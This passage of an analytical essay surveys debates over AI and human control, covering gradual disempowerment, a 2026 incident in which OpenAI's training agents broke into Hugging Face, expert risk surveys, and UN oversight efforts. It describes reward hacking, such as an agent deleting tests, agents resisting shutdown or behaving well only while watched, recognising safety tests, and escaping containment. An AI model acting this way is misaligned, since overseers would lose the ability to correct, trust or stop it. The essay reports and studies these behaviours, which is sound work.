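People put up surprisingly little resistance in the account of gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process, even though people form movements, go on strike and change their minds about technologies. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. A slow process also gives people time to understand what is going wrong, and they could use powerful AI to help fix it.

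Duvenaud expects voters to demand that humans stay in charge and politicians to promise it, but he thinks competition with other countries will stop governments from keeping that promise. He points out that no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. But competition doesn't always prevent restraint, since governments later negotiated limits on those weapons.

In his objection to the gradual scenario, Jedlička argues that the worst disruption could come from conflict as people react to the powerful AI they expect. He calls such a sudden break in society a social singularity. If he is right, the gradual scenario is less likely to unfold as described, but the alternative may not be peaceful.

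Some people would welcome a handover. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and the critic argues that it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI make the decisions it would make better. Duvenaud answers that people can hand over decisions later if they keep control now, but can't choose to take control back once they have lost it. This is a good reason to be slow about irreversible steps, but not to refuse every kind of delegation. Waiting also does harm if human leaders are making terrible decisions in the meantime.

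### An agent with the wrong goal

A sudden loss of control requires an AI agent that has a goal its makers did not intend, is capable of pursuing that goal, and operates in an environment that allows it to.

Training can give an AI agent a goal its developers didn't intend. Developers reward an agent for scoring well on some measure, and it may learn to raise the score without doing what they wanted. For instance, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering if the agent interferes with the scoring process itself. Greater capability doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that is good at getting round obstacles may also get round a safety restriction that prevents it from scoring well.

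Even a very capable agent can do little harm without access to anything. But people give agents access because agents need it to be useful. Dana's agent could not have sent her resignation without access to her email account.

Such an agent could have a reason to resist being switched off without hating anyone, because it would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it kept running. If it could work this out, it would also have a reason to behave well for as long as people could easily stop it, so they could infer little from its good record about what it would do later. Loss of control could then look sudden even if the agent had had the goal for months. Capable agents will not necessarily behave this way. One that cared only about finishing its current task might have no reason to resist a shutdown afterwards, and developers can try to train agents to accept being switched off at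 any point.

Gradual loss of control could make a sudden loss easier, since a society that runs on AI agents gives them a great deal of access. Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future begins with some gradual disempowerment and ends in a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. He estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. This is a personal judgement, and the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't by itself justify a number anywhere near that high.

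### The UN Panel's brief on the 2026 incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, and no human directed the individual steps. The UN Panel examined the incident in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. It drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three conditions for loss of control had been present at once.

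The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are improving more slowly than AI capabilities. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. More capable agents may be better at all of this, so people may not be able to stop the next ones even though they stopped these. The Panel also warned that such failures can cross borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

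The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it also did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will remain controllable. That seems right, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often to expect it. The press release goes further, concluding that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a strong conclusion to base on one case, even with other research to support it.

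The Panel counts control as lost once people can no longer reliably steer, limit or stop the system. Whether that happened during the incident depends on how much weight one gives to "reliably". People did stop these agents, but only after the agents had got into another company's systems. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to a timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

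Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery. They would rather rely on established rules of corporate liability. The two explanations are compatible, since OpenAI was responsible both for how it trained the agents and for the environment where it ran them. Better security might have contained the agents that summer without changing what they were trying to do. Liability could give companies a reason to improve both security and training, but it doesn't provide a method for training an agent with the right goal.

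80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on large global problems, is more alarmed than the Panel and thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It lists early responses to the incident, including questions from the US Congress, an industry pledge and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. These responses are signs of the resistance Jedlička expects, though people can react to a break-in much more easily than to a slow decline in the value of their work.

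### What 272 experts expect

Forecasts of these dangers rest mostly on judgement, so it helps to know how widely experts share them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030, giving severity and likelihood only for risks within their expertise.

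They considered one future in which organisations and governments carry on as they are, and another in which these make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These were their average estimates of the chance of catastrophe for four risks that bear on human control:

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
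| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The survey treated loss of human agency and autonomy as a separate risk, and the experts did not place it among the five most severe. With mitigations, they put no risk below 5% and only five others above 10%, so their estimate for this one was between 5% and 10%. Gradual disempowerment would probably take much longer than five years, though, so a lower figure for 2030 is weak evidence of whether it will eventually happen.

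"Catastrophe" here also covers very different outcomes: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion. Forecasters in tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths estimated only a 0.01–0.35% chance by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

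The experts disagreed widely about what to worry about most. When asked for their top three concerns, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% named concentration of power. If everyone had picked at random, 12.5% would have named each risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. This may be because the severity scale missed something the experts cared about, or because they were naming familiar risks outside their own fields.

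The experts agreed much more about who would be hurt. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", including the vulnerability of AI users to concentrated power. They gave the public relatively little responsibility for preventing harm and assigned most of it to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, the institutions that could come to need the public least if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

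## The case that the fear is overstated or aimed at the wrong target

People who reject or redirect these fears have different reasons, not all compatible. Some expect AI to change society about as slowly as electricity did. Others blame the companies that build it, or object to restrictions meant to protect its users. The most basic objection comes from philosophers who doubt that human thought was ever confined to the head.

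### Minds that extend into tools

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses an example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Pressing a button turns a shape by 90 degrees in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button. Imagining the turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds, so players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to describe the button differently because it is outside the skull. In their view, a process that we would call thinking if it happened in the head is thinking wherever it happens.

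Clark and Chalmers argue that some beliefs can be stored outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Another person, Inga, remembers the address, and she believed it even before she recalled it. On their view, Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

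If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking AI away and seeing how people manage is a less reliable way to test whether it has damaged their judgement. Otto would manage badly without his notebook, but that would not show that the notebook had damaged his mind. The test is still useful if the tool might disappear or go wrong. For a tool to count as part of the mind, Clark and Chalmers require it to be reliably available when its user needs it, though they allow occasional gaps, since sleep and drink also interrupt the brain.

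Four features of Otto's case support the claim that the notebook holds his beliefs:

- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts the information automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously accepted it at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Philosophers still disagree about how much these conditions should count. Dana's chatbot meets the first two if she consults it about everything and the service keeps running. She can meet the third by automatically accepting whatever the chatbot writes, but that would show automation bias. Otto can safely accept what he reads because he wrote it himself. If Dana checks every reply, she is thinking well but treating the chatbot as an adviser. The fourth condition rules out nearly everything new that a chatbot produces. For example, Dana had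 never considered its explanation of her manager's behaviour before it appeared on her screen. Only details that she supplied herself, and that the chatbot stored, would meet this condition.

So the chatbot's answers aren't already Dana's beliefs, but her conversation with it could still be part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers give the example of people brainstorming around a table, who do together what would be much harder for one of them alone. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) later applies the idea to chatbots themselves. It describes Digital Andy, a chatbot that looks up philosophical material when it answers, and discusses whether the model and the material together form an extended system. Someone who thinks with such a chatbot also relies on whatever sources its developer has connected to it.

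None of the four conditions concerns who owns the tool. If the company that sold Otto his notebook could rewrite its pages overnight, he would walk to the wrong street and feel as sure of the address as ever. A chatbot's owner can change how it answers in much the same way. This probably doesn't stop a chatbot from being part of a mind, since illness and drugs also alter brains without permission. But if a chatbot is part of a mind, a company can alter part of its customers' minds for commercial reasons. The idea of the extended mind therefore makes it look normal to depend on tools, but it also makes control over those tools matter more.

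In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) go further than Clark and Chalmers, arguing that AI is becoming part of the self, so it makes little sense to keep it safe by controlling it from outside. They propose instead that people and AI systems keep each other in check, with people responsible for goals and values. They worry about people handing over their thinking without any structure, so they want AI systems to give reasons, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

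They also distinguish relying on AI too much or too little overall from relying on it on the wrong occasions. Dana might consult the chatbot on half of her decisions, which could be the right share, but choose the half in which her own judgement was better.

Their answer to the control problem is less convincing. They argue that human supervision fails once a tool has changed how the supervisor thinks, but mutual regulation seems to face the same difficulty, because it relies on the same person's judgement. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested their framework. One measure they suggest is how far a person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which would be useful, though complete agreement might only mean that the AI was right.

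*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) discusses authenticity, creative atrophy and alienation as possible problems when generative AI takes part in thought. Someone who uses a notebook as a memory aid usually knows what he wants to write before he opens it, but a chatbot can finish a person's sentence while she is still working out what she means.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

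Narayanan set out the latest version of the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* A new technology changes the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, companies build products, early users try them, and organisations rearrange themselves to take advantage of them. The last stage takes decades. When factory owners first got electricity, they replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and left everything else alone, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever it was needed and organise the factory around the assembly line. Narayanan thinks the last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

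One obstacle is reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always complete the same seven tasks in ten, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A hospital could use the first agent for those seven tasks but could hardly use the second, yet tests that measure only accuracy give both the same score. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

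Narayanan expects people to remain in charge, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. He grants that AI systems that owned companies and hired and fired people would be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if they were aligned, but he thinks people can refuse to allow this. He also shares part of the worry about skill, saying that people who use AI for work they haven't mastered may lose what little skill they have. He calls this a "dependence spiral" and tries to master a task before using AI for it.

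Part of Narayanan's talk soon became outdated. He said that, except in a few narrow cases, language models seemed nowhere close to the creative leaps that connect distant fields. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Four weeks later, according to Häggström's *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026), the company released 722 papers, each solving a famous open problem. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Lin (2026) writes in *Intelligence as Infrastructure* that machines now do mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived.

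This progress is consistent with Narayanan's broader claim that AI improves faster at tasks whose results are easy to verify, because a computer can check a proof. But it shows that such tasks can demand far more creativity than he allowed. Lin adds that many experimental scientists see AI's progress very differently than mathematicians do. Proofs also don't shorten the 10 to 15 years that Narayanan says a medical treatment can spend in clinical trials.

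The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that sceptics used to say they would worry about an AI takeover once AI agents escaped containment and solved problems like Navier–Stokes. Both have now happened, and Aaronson objects that some sceptics respond by asking for a different sign. This is a reasonable complaint against people who made AI's capabilities their test, but it has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main argument is about how long institutions take to change.

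Slow adoption by organisations protects people from only some dangers. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted in May 2026 that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but he was much more worried about its risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Neither does an agent that breaks out during testing, as OpenAI's did that summer. Individuals don't have to wait either, since Dana can start asking a chatbot for advice in an afternoon. Slow adoption is most relevant to gradual disempowerment, which it may only postpone.

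To address misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that safety doesn't depend on keeping a capability secret. They are wary of measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. Governments could somewhat control the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading systems within months. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy, but it is less helpful when the danger comes from a developer's own agents, because then the developer is directly responsible.

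Not all critics of AI accept the label "normal technology". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. Others think the argument over how powerful the machines are leaves out the people who make them.

### The people behind the machines

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* states that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened this tendency, and that executives decided to release them. Salvaggio calls the report's way of writing the "system from nowhere" because it describes what AI does without mentioning who built it or why.

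Salvaggio traces the problem to the Panel's definition of AI and compares that definition with earlier ones from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union's AI Act.

| Definition | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | a matter of design |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | a property that varies between systems |
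| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | a matter of design |
| UN Panel, 2026 | no mention | a property that varies between systems |

The Panel also writes that AI systems "perceive, learn and act" and that they learn from experience represented by data. Salvaggio argues that "experience" makes the machine sound like a person. It also hides where the data came from, including the artists and writers whose work went into it and the people who labelled it. The wording could have wide effects. In its press release of 1 July 2026, the UN calls the report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and countries without their own AI researchers may have few other sources to rely on.

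According to Salvaggio, warnings about human extinction make this worse. They are free advertising for the power of the companies' products, and they draw attention to what the system can do and away from who made it do that. The human rights organisation Manushya Foundation likewise urges the Panel to make ownership and the business model of big technology companies its central finding.

Salvaggio is right that the choice of words affects which remedies come to mind. Saying that chatbots "develop" sycophancy makes it sound like a disease that researchers must cure, but if companies reward chatbots for pleasing people, a regulator can ask the companies to reward something else. Salvaggio's preferred model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which regularly reminds its readers that human activity causes global warming.

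One reply is that a report can describe what AI agents do without excusing their makers, just as climate scientists explain how the atmosphere behaves and also say who is warming it. The UN Panel partly does this already. Salvaggio quotes its statement that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, but thinks most of the report undermines it. Another article in Tech Policy Press notes the Panel's warning about concentrated power, but cautions that the Panel's proposed Global AI Fund could leave poorer countries dependent on the same companies.

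Returning to the 2019 definition would not necessarily make companies more accountable either. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. If the law covered only systems that pursue objectives defined by humans, a company might argue that it didn't apply because its agent had pursued a different objective. A definition that includes unintended objectives rules out that argument.

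Salvaggio goes too far in treating such behaviour as engineered, since training can produce results developers didn't intend. A company that pays salespeople on commission may not intend them to lie to customers, but it is still responsible for the lies and needs to know why they happen.

The warnings can work as advertising and still be true. Whether they crowd out other concerns is an empirical question. Concentrated power was a common concern in Saeri and colleagues' survey, so talk of misalignment has evidently not made experts forget about it, though politicians and the public may be easier to distract.

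### When protection becomes paternalism

AI can give people more say over their own lives. Suppose Dana can't afford an employment lawyer. A chatbot reads her contract, explains that she will lose her bonus if she resigns this week, and helps her prepare for a difficult meeting. A well-designed AI tutor can do something similar for a student.

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, focus on people for whom long conversations with a chatbot are an important way of thinking. Some are neurodivergent, meaning that their minds work differently from what most institutions expect, as in autism. With a chatbot they don't have to monitor facial expressions, guess at implied meanings or hide how they normally behave, and they can stay on one subject as long as they like. Many of these users understand what a chatbot is. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that companies and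 regulators nevertheless treat such conversations as a mistake to be corrected, and treat users who disagree as further evidence of the problem. Diego's therapist similarly took Diego's disagreement with his digital twin as a symptom.

Bye and Kuhlmann's main example is OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many of them protested, and commentators took the protests as proof of dangerous dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann also object to less visible changes. When a conversation becomes too long, a company may end it or replace the earlier part with a summary. Memory features save facts about the user but not the line of thought that the user and chatbot had developed together. Some chatbots interrupt with reminders to take a break, or pass sensitive messages to a different model.

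Bye and Kuhlmann argue that changes like these can infringe cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes without interference. Scholars developed this idea in response to drugs, brain devices and surveillance. If a chatbot is part of how someone thinks, a company that alters it is intervening in that person's thinking. Even if the extended mind thesis is false and the chatbot only supports a person's reasoning, they say, a company that disrupts this support needs a justification in proportion to what the person loses.

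They accept that chatbots have severely harmed some people and that companies have a duty of care, especially to children and people in crisis. But they object that institutions count the harm of too much attachment and not the harm of wrongly interfering with it. If, hypothetically, one long conversation in a hundred is harmful and a company cuts all of them short, it cuts short 99 useful ones for each harm it prevents. That may be well worth it to prevent a suicide, but probably not to prevent one late night.

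One reply is that freedom from interference doesn't normally include a right to have a company continue its service. A therapist may retire even if a patient thinks better with her. A chatbot's existing design also influences how people think, so leaving it unchanged isn't neutral. If the old version flattered its users, keeping it could interfere with their thinking more than replacing it would.

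It is also hard to know how much weight to give users' own accounts. Users know best what a conversation helps them to do, but they may be poor judges of whether it has misled them about other people. Bye and Kuhlmann's comparison with addictive drugs is useful here. Most people who take such a drug don't become dependent, so doctors assess each patient individually. A company could similarly look for signs of harm in a user's conversations before restricting that user, though this would mean closer surveillance of very private material.

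The argument for cognitive liberty therefore makes a good case that companies should explain significant changes to their chatbots, give reasons for them and let users object, but it doesn't show that companies must keep the chatbots unchanged. Giving people time to finish and save their work with an old model would cost much less than keeping that model forever. Bye and Kuhlmann also point out that companion apps encourage attachment for profit while general chatbots are designed to prevent it, and neither lets the user choose.

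### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk an adult may choose to run. But the two sides also disagree about four matters of fact:

- Does using AI make people worse at judging and reasoning for themselves, or does it free them to practise on harder problems? An extended-mind theorist would want to test people both with the tool and without it.
- Do chatbots lead people to hold beliefs they have no good reason to hold, and do they do so more than the friends, websites and experts that people would otherwise consult?
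- Do users' values and accounts of themselves drift towards what the system supplies, or do they use it to express what they already cared about? Bye and Kuhlmann's defence of long conversations is much stronger if the second is more common.
- When an AI system goes wrong, do the people in charge notice, and can they stop it in time? Narayanan's crane operator is a good model only if they usually do and can.

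## How the United Nations has framed the concern, and where states disagree

Governments began including the concern in international documents before anyone had settled these factual questions. Countries as different as France and Russia now agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about which people should have that control. UN bodies have paid much less attention to people's ability to think for themselves than to making AI systems safe and sharing their benefits.

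### A promise of human oversight

In 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology. They committed to ensuring human oversight of technology in ways that support development and human rights, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes this commitment when it explains its own role. They also promised to promote AI literacy, so that people know what these systems can and can't do. The commitment to oversight fits Dana's email agent better than her chatbot, because someone else can supervise the emails an agent sends, but there is no obvious person besides Dana to supervise a conversation that changes her mind.

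The General Assembly then created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* traces it to a commitment in the Compact. Its themes include transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight", according to a United Nations transcript. Neither institution can make binding rules or address military uses of AI.

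The consensus soon looked weak. The Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025, and the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises the speeches. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was talking mainly about weapons when he told the Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". Yoshua Bengio, who later became the Panel's co-chair, spoke about AI in general and warned that scientists still don't know how to design systems that will always follow instructions. David Lammy, speaking for Britain, said that superintelligence was on the horizon, "able to operate, coordinate, and act on our behalf", according to the UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*.

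The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, delivered the statement and counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. The General Assembly still held an initial session of the Global Dialogue the next day.

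Guterres reminded the Council that states had managed dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety, according to a United Nations transcript. All states want safe flights, so they lose little by sharing accident reports, but nuclear rivals have to give up an advantage over each other and need some way to check that the other side has done the same. Reporting AI incidents looks more like aviation safety, while limiting the most capable systems looks more like arms control.

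### What the UN Panel asserts about control

The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Panel's members, who include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian, serve in a personal capacity. Their job is to document the evidence and the disagreements among scientists without prescribing policy. The report represents a broad consensus, so individual members may not agree with every sentence.

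The report's central warning, according to the UN's page for it, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. On the same page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern well but may get it too late to act on it. Taken alone, this dilemma would justify almost any precaution. It is a good reason to act early against irreversible harms, but a weaker one where harm builds slowly and governments can change course.

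The UN Panel claims that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of them grows significantly, and that present methods of oversight can't manage this risk. One reason is that these methods work poorly on a system that hides its aims. An AI agent may act as if it shares its developer's goals during training. It may also recognise a safety test and behave better than usual, so passing the test doesn't show how it normally behaves.

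Another reason is that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. The Panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard. Developers also reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make the resulting systems harder to control.

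The Panel is equally blunt about human oversight, the Compact's preferred remedy. It says nobody has yet made oversight a measurable requirement that specifies when a person steps in, what they can undo and who answers for the result. Adding a reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. The Panel says people should concentrate on tasks that are highly uncertain, depend on context, call for ethical judgement or are hard to check automatically. By that standard, Dana would do better to decide the leaving date and the tone of her letter than to skim every email her agent sends.

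Until somebody defines oversight, nobody can prove whether a government that signed the Compact has kept its promise.

### What it asserts about thought

The Panel's main claim about thought warns of epistemic erosion, describing two related effects that make it harder to tell truth from falsehood. First, once convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Second, anyone with a language model can post thousands of comments that seem to come from different people, making a fringe opinion look popular.

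In both cases people may be reasoning as well as they ever did, but they reach worse conclusions because their evidence is worse. Similarly, a careful juror can do little with a recording that may be forged. A reliable way to authenticate recordings would help the juror, but it wouldn't address Dana's risk of losing the habit of weighing evidence.

The Panel's evidence for harm to real elections is mixed. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election, which the Panel calls the first annulment because of digital interference. Test accounts on a platform had reportedly seen far more content supporting one candidate than supporting a rival, but the platform disputed this, and the Panel says the role of amplification is still contested. The case also concerns what a platform showed people, whether or not AI had written it. Another study found 82 deepfakes of public figures in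 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. That is few for a period with so many elections, but researchers can only count the deepfakes they find, and a single one can reach millions of voters.

The Panel has better support for the idea that companies can train a chatbot to be more persuasive, and that its false claims can be as persuasive as its true ones. It therefore wants governments to focus less on individual pieces of content and more on how companies design the systems that target and amplify them. Of all its proposals, this one is closest to Dana's situation. No single reply from her chatbot was false enough for a moderator to remove, but a regulator could ask why the company had trained it to keep agreeing with her.

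One chapter, "Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety", uses the word "autonomy" only in its title. Elsewhere in the report, the word usually refers to the growing autonomy of machines, and once to the autonomy of countries, which increasingly need computing power within their own borders to remain autonomous.

Much of the chapter is about language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers optimise AI for a small fraction of them. Translation software working in Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Such errors are a serious danger, but a different one from relying too much on a system that works well.

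The passages on companion chatbots are more relevant to the subject. The Panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. Chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company, but they can also encourage dependence and make users easier to manipulate. The Panel treats this mostly as a mental health risk, especially when a chatbot responds badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. It hardly discusses whether users who are mentally well are still making their own decisions.

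The Panel lists AI's effects on human flourishing and autonomy among the subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions. It adds that the path from individual conversations to effects on a whole society, such as epistemic erosion, "remains poorly understood". Existing studies don't follow people over time.

This seems to conflict with an earlier chapter, which calls epistemic erosion a foundational threat to democratic society. The two statements are compatible if a "threat" is something that could happen and would be grave if it did. But someone who reads only the earlier chapter will think the danger is better established than it is. The evidence is stronger for the Panel's claims about control, since researchers have directly observed AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, though only in laboratories when the report came out. Nobody has similarly observed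 a society becoming less able to tell what is true because its members talk to chatbots.

### What delegations agreed on in Geneva

The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that Guterres appealed for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI. According to a United Nations transcript of a later session, he also wanted common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying them.

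The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. In remarks that IT-Online published, Tammsaar had called for "meaningful human oversight" and hoped that the meeting would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", an ambitious comparison to the signing of the UN Charter in that city in 1945.

The co-chairs released an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw views beginning to converge in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

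- AI could do a great deal for sustainable development, as long as countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it well.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and particularly the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring governments and others together.

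None of the four mentions human agency or human oversight, although oversight was one of the Dialogue's themes. eTrade for all reports that panellists in the discussions said AI safety systems often have too little human oversight. The co-chairs may have thought that human rights covered the point. Governments also find it easier to endorse oversight in a speech than to agree on what it requires, which is the problem the Panel had identified a few days earlier.

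Protecting children stood out as an area where cooperation looked possible. Guterres had said at the opening that any future agreement must protect them from manipulation, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It makes sense that governments began with children, because few people object to paternalism towards them, while protecting adults from persuasive chatbots is much more contentious, for the reasons Bye and Kuhlmann give. But the UN Panel points out that barring minors from chatbots would not protect adults.

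States may also agree less on human rights than the co-chairs' list suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two colleagues, compares the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted human-centred AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement by the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

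The omission of human rights matters because governments can steer what people think, just as companies can. The Panel cites research across 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. It says that state control of the media might shape AI's output through the training data. An agreement that shared out AI fairly among states could leave citizens exposed to their own government's version of it. But leaving human rights out of one statement is weak evidence of hostility to them, and Japan's statement left them out too.

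The sharpest complaints came from civil society. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects that discussion of concentrated power and corporate responsibility seldom established who was responsible for what, and that domestic surveillance and the use of AI in war were largely missing. It also finds no clear path from talk to action. The lack of one is also why so many governments were willing to come. The Center on International Cooperation describes the same trade-off, in which universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it hard for members to agree on anything of substance.

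### Whose control?

By September 2026 the subject had become central to UN politics. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Days before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

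On 23 September, two days after the Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

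All five permanent members sent speakers. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers what they said. The Center on International Cooperation's account also includes Kratsios's remark about global governance.

| Country | On control | On who should make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks | States together, through the UN |
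| United Kingdom | Safeguards must be in place before people can enjoy AI's full benefits | Governments, which must ensure safety and make companies transparent |
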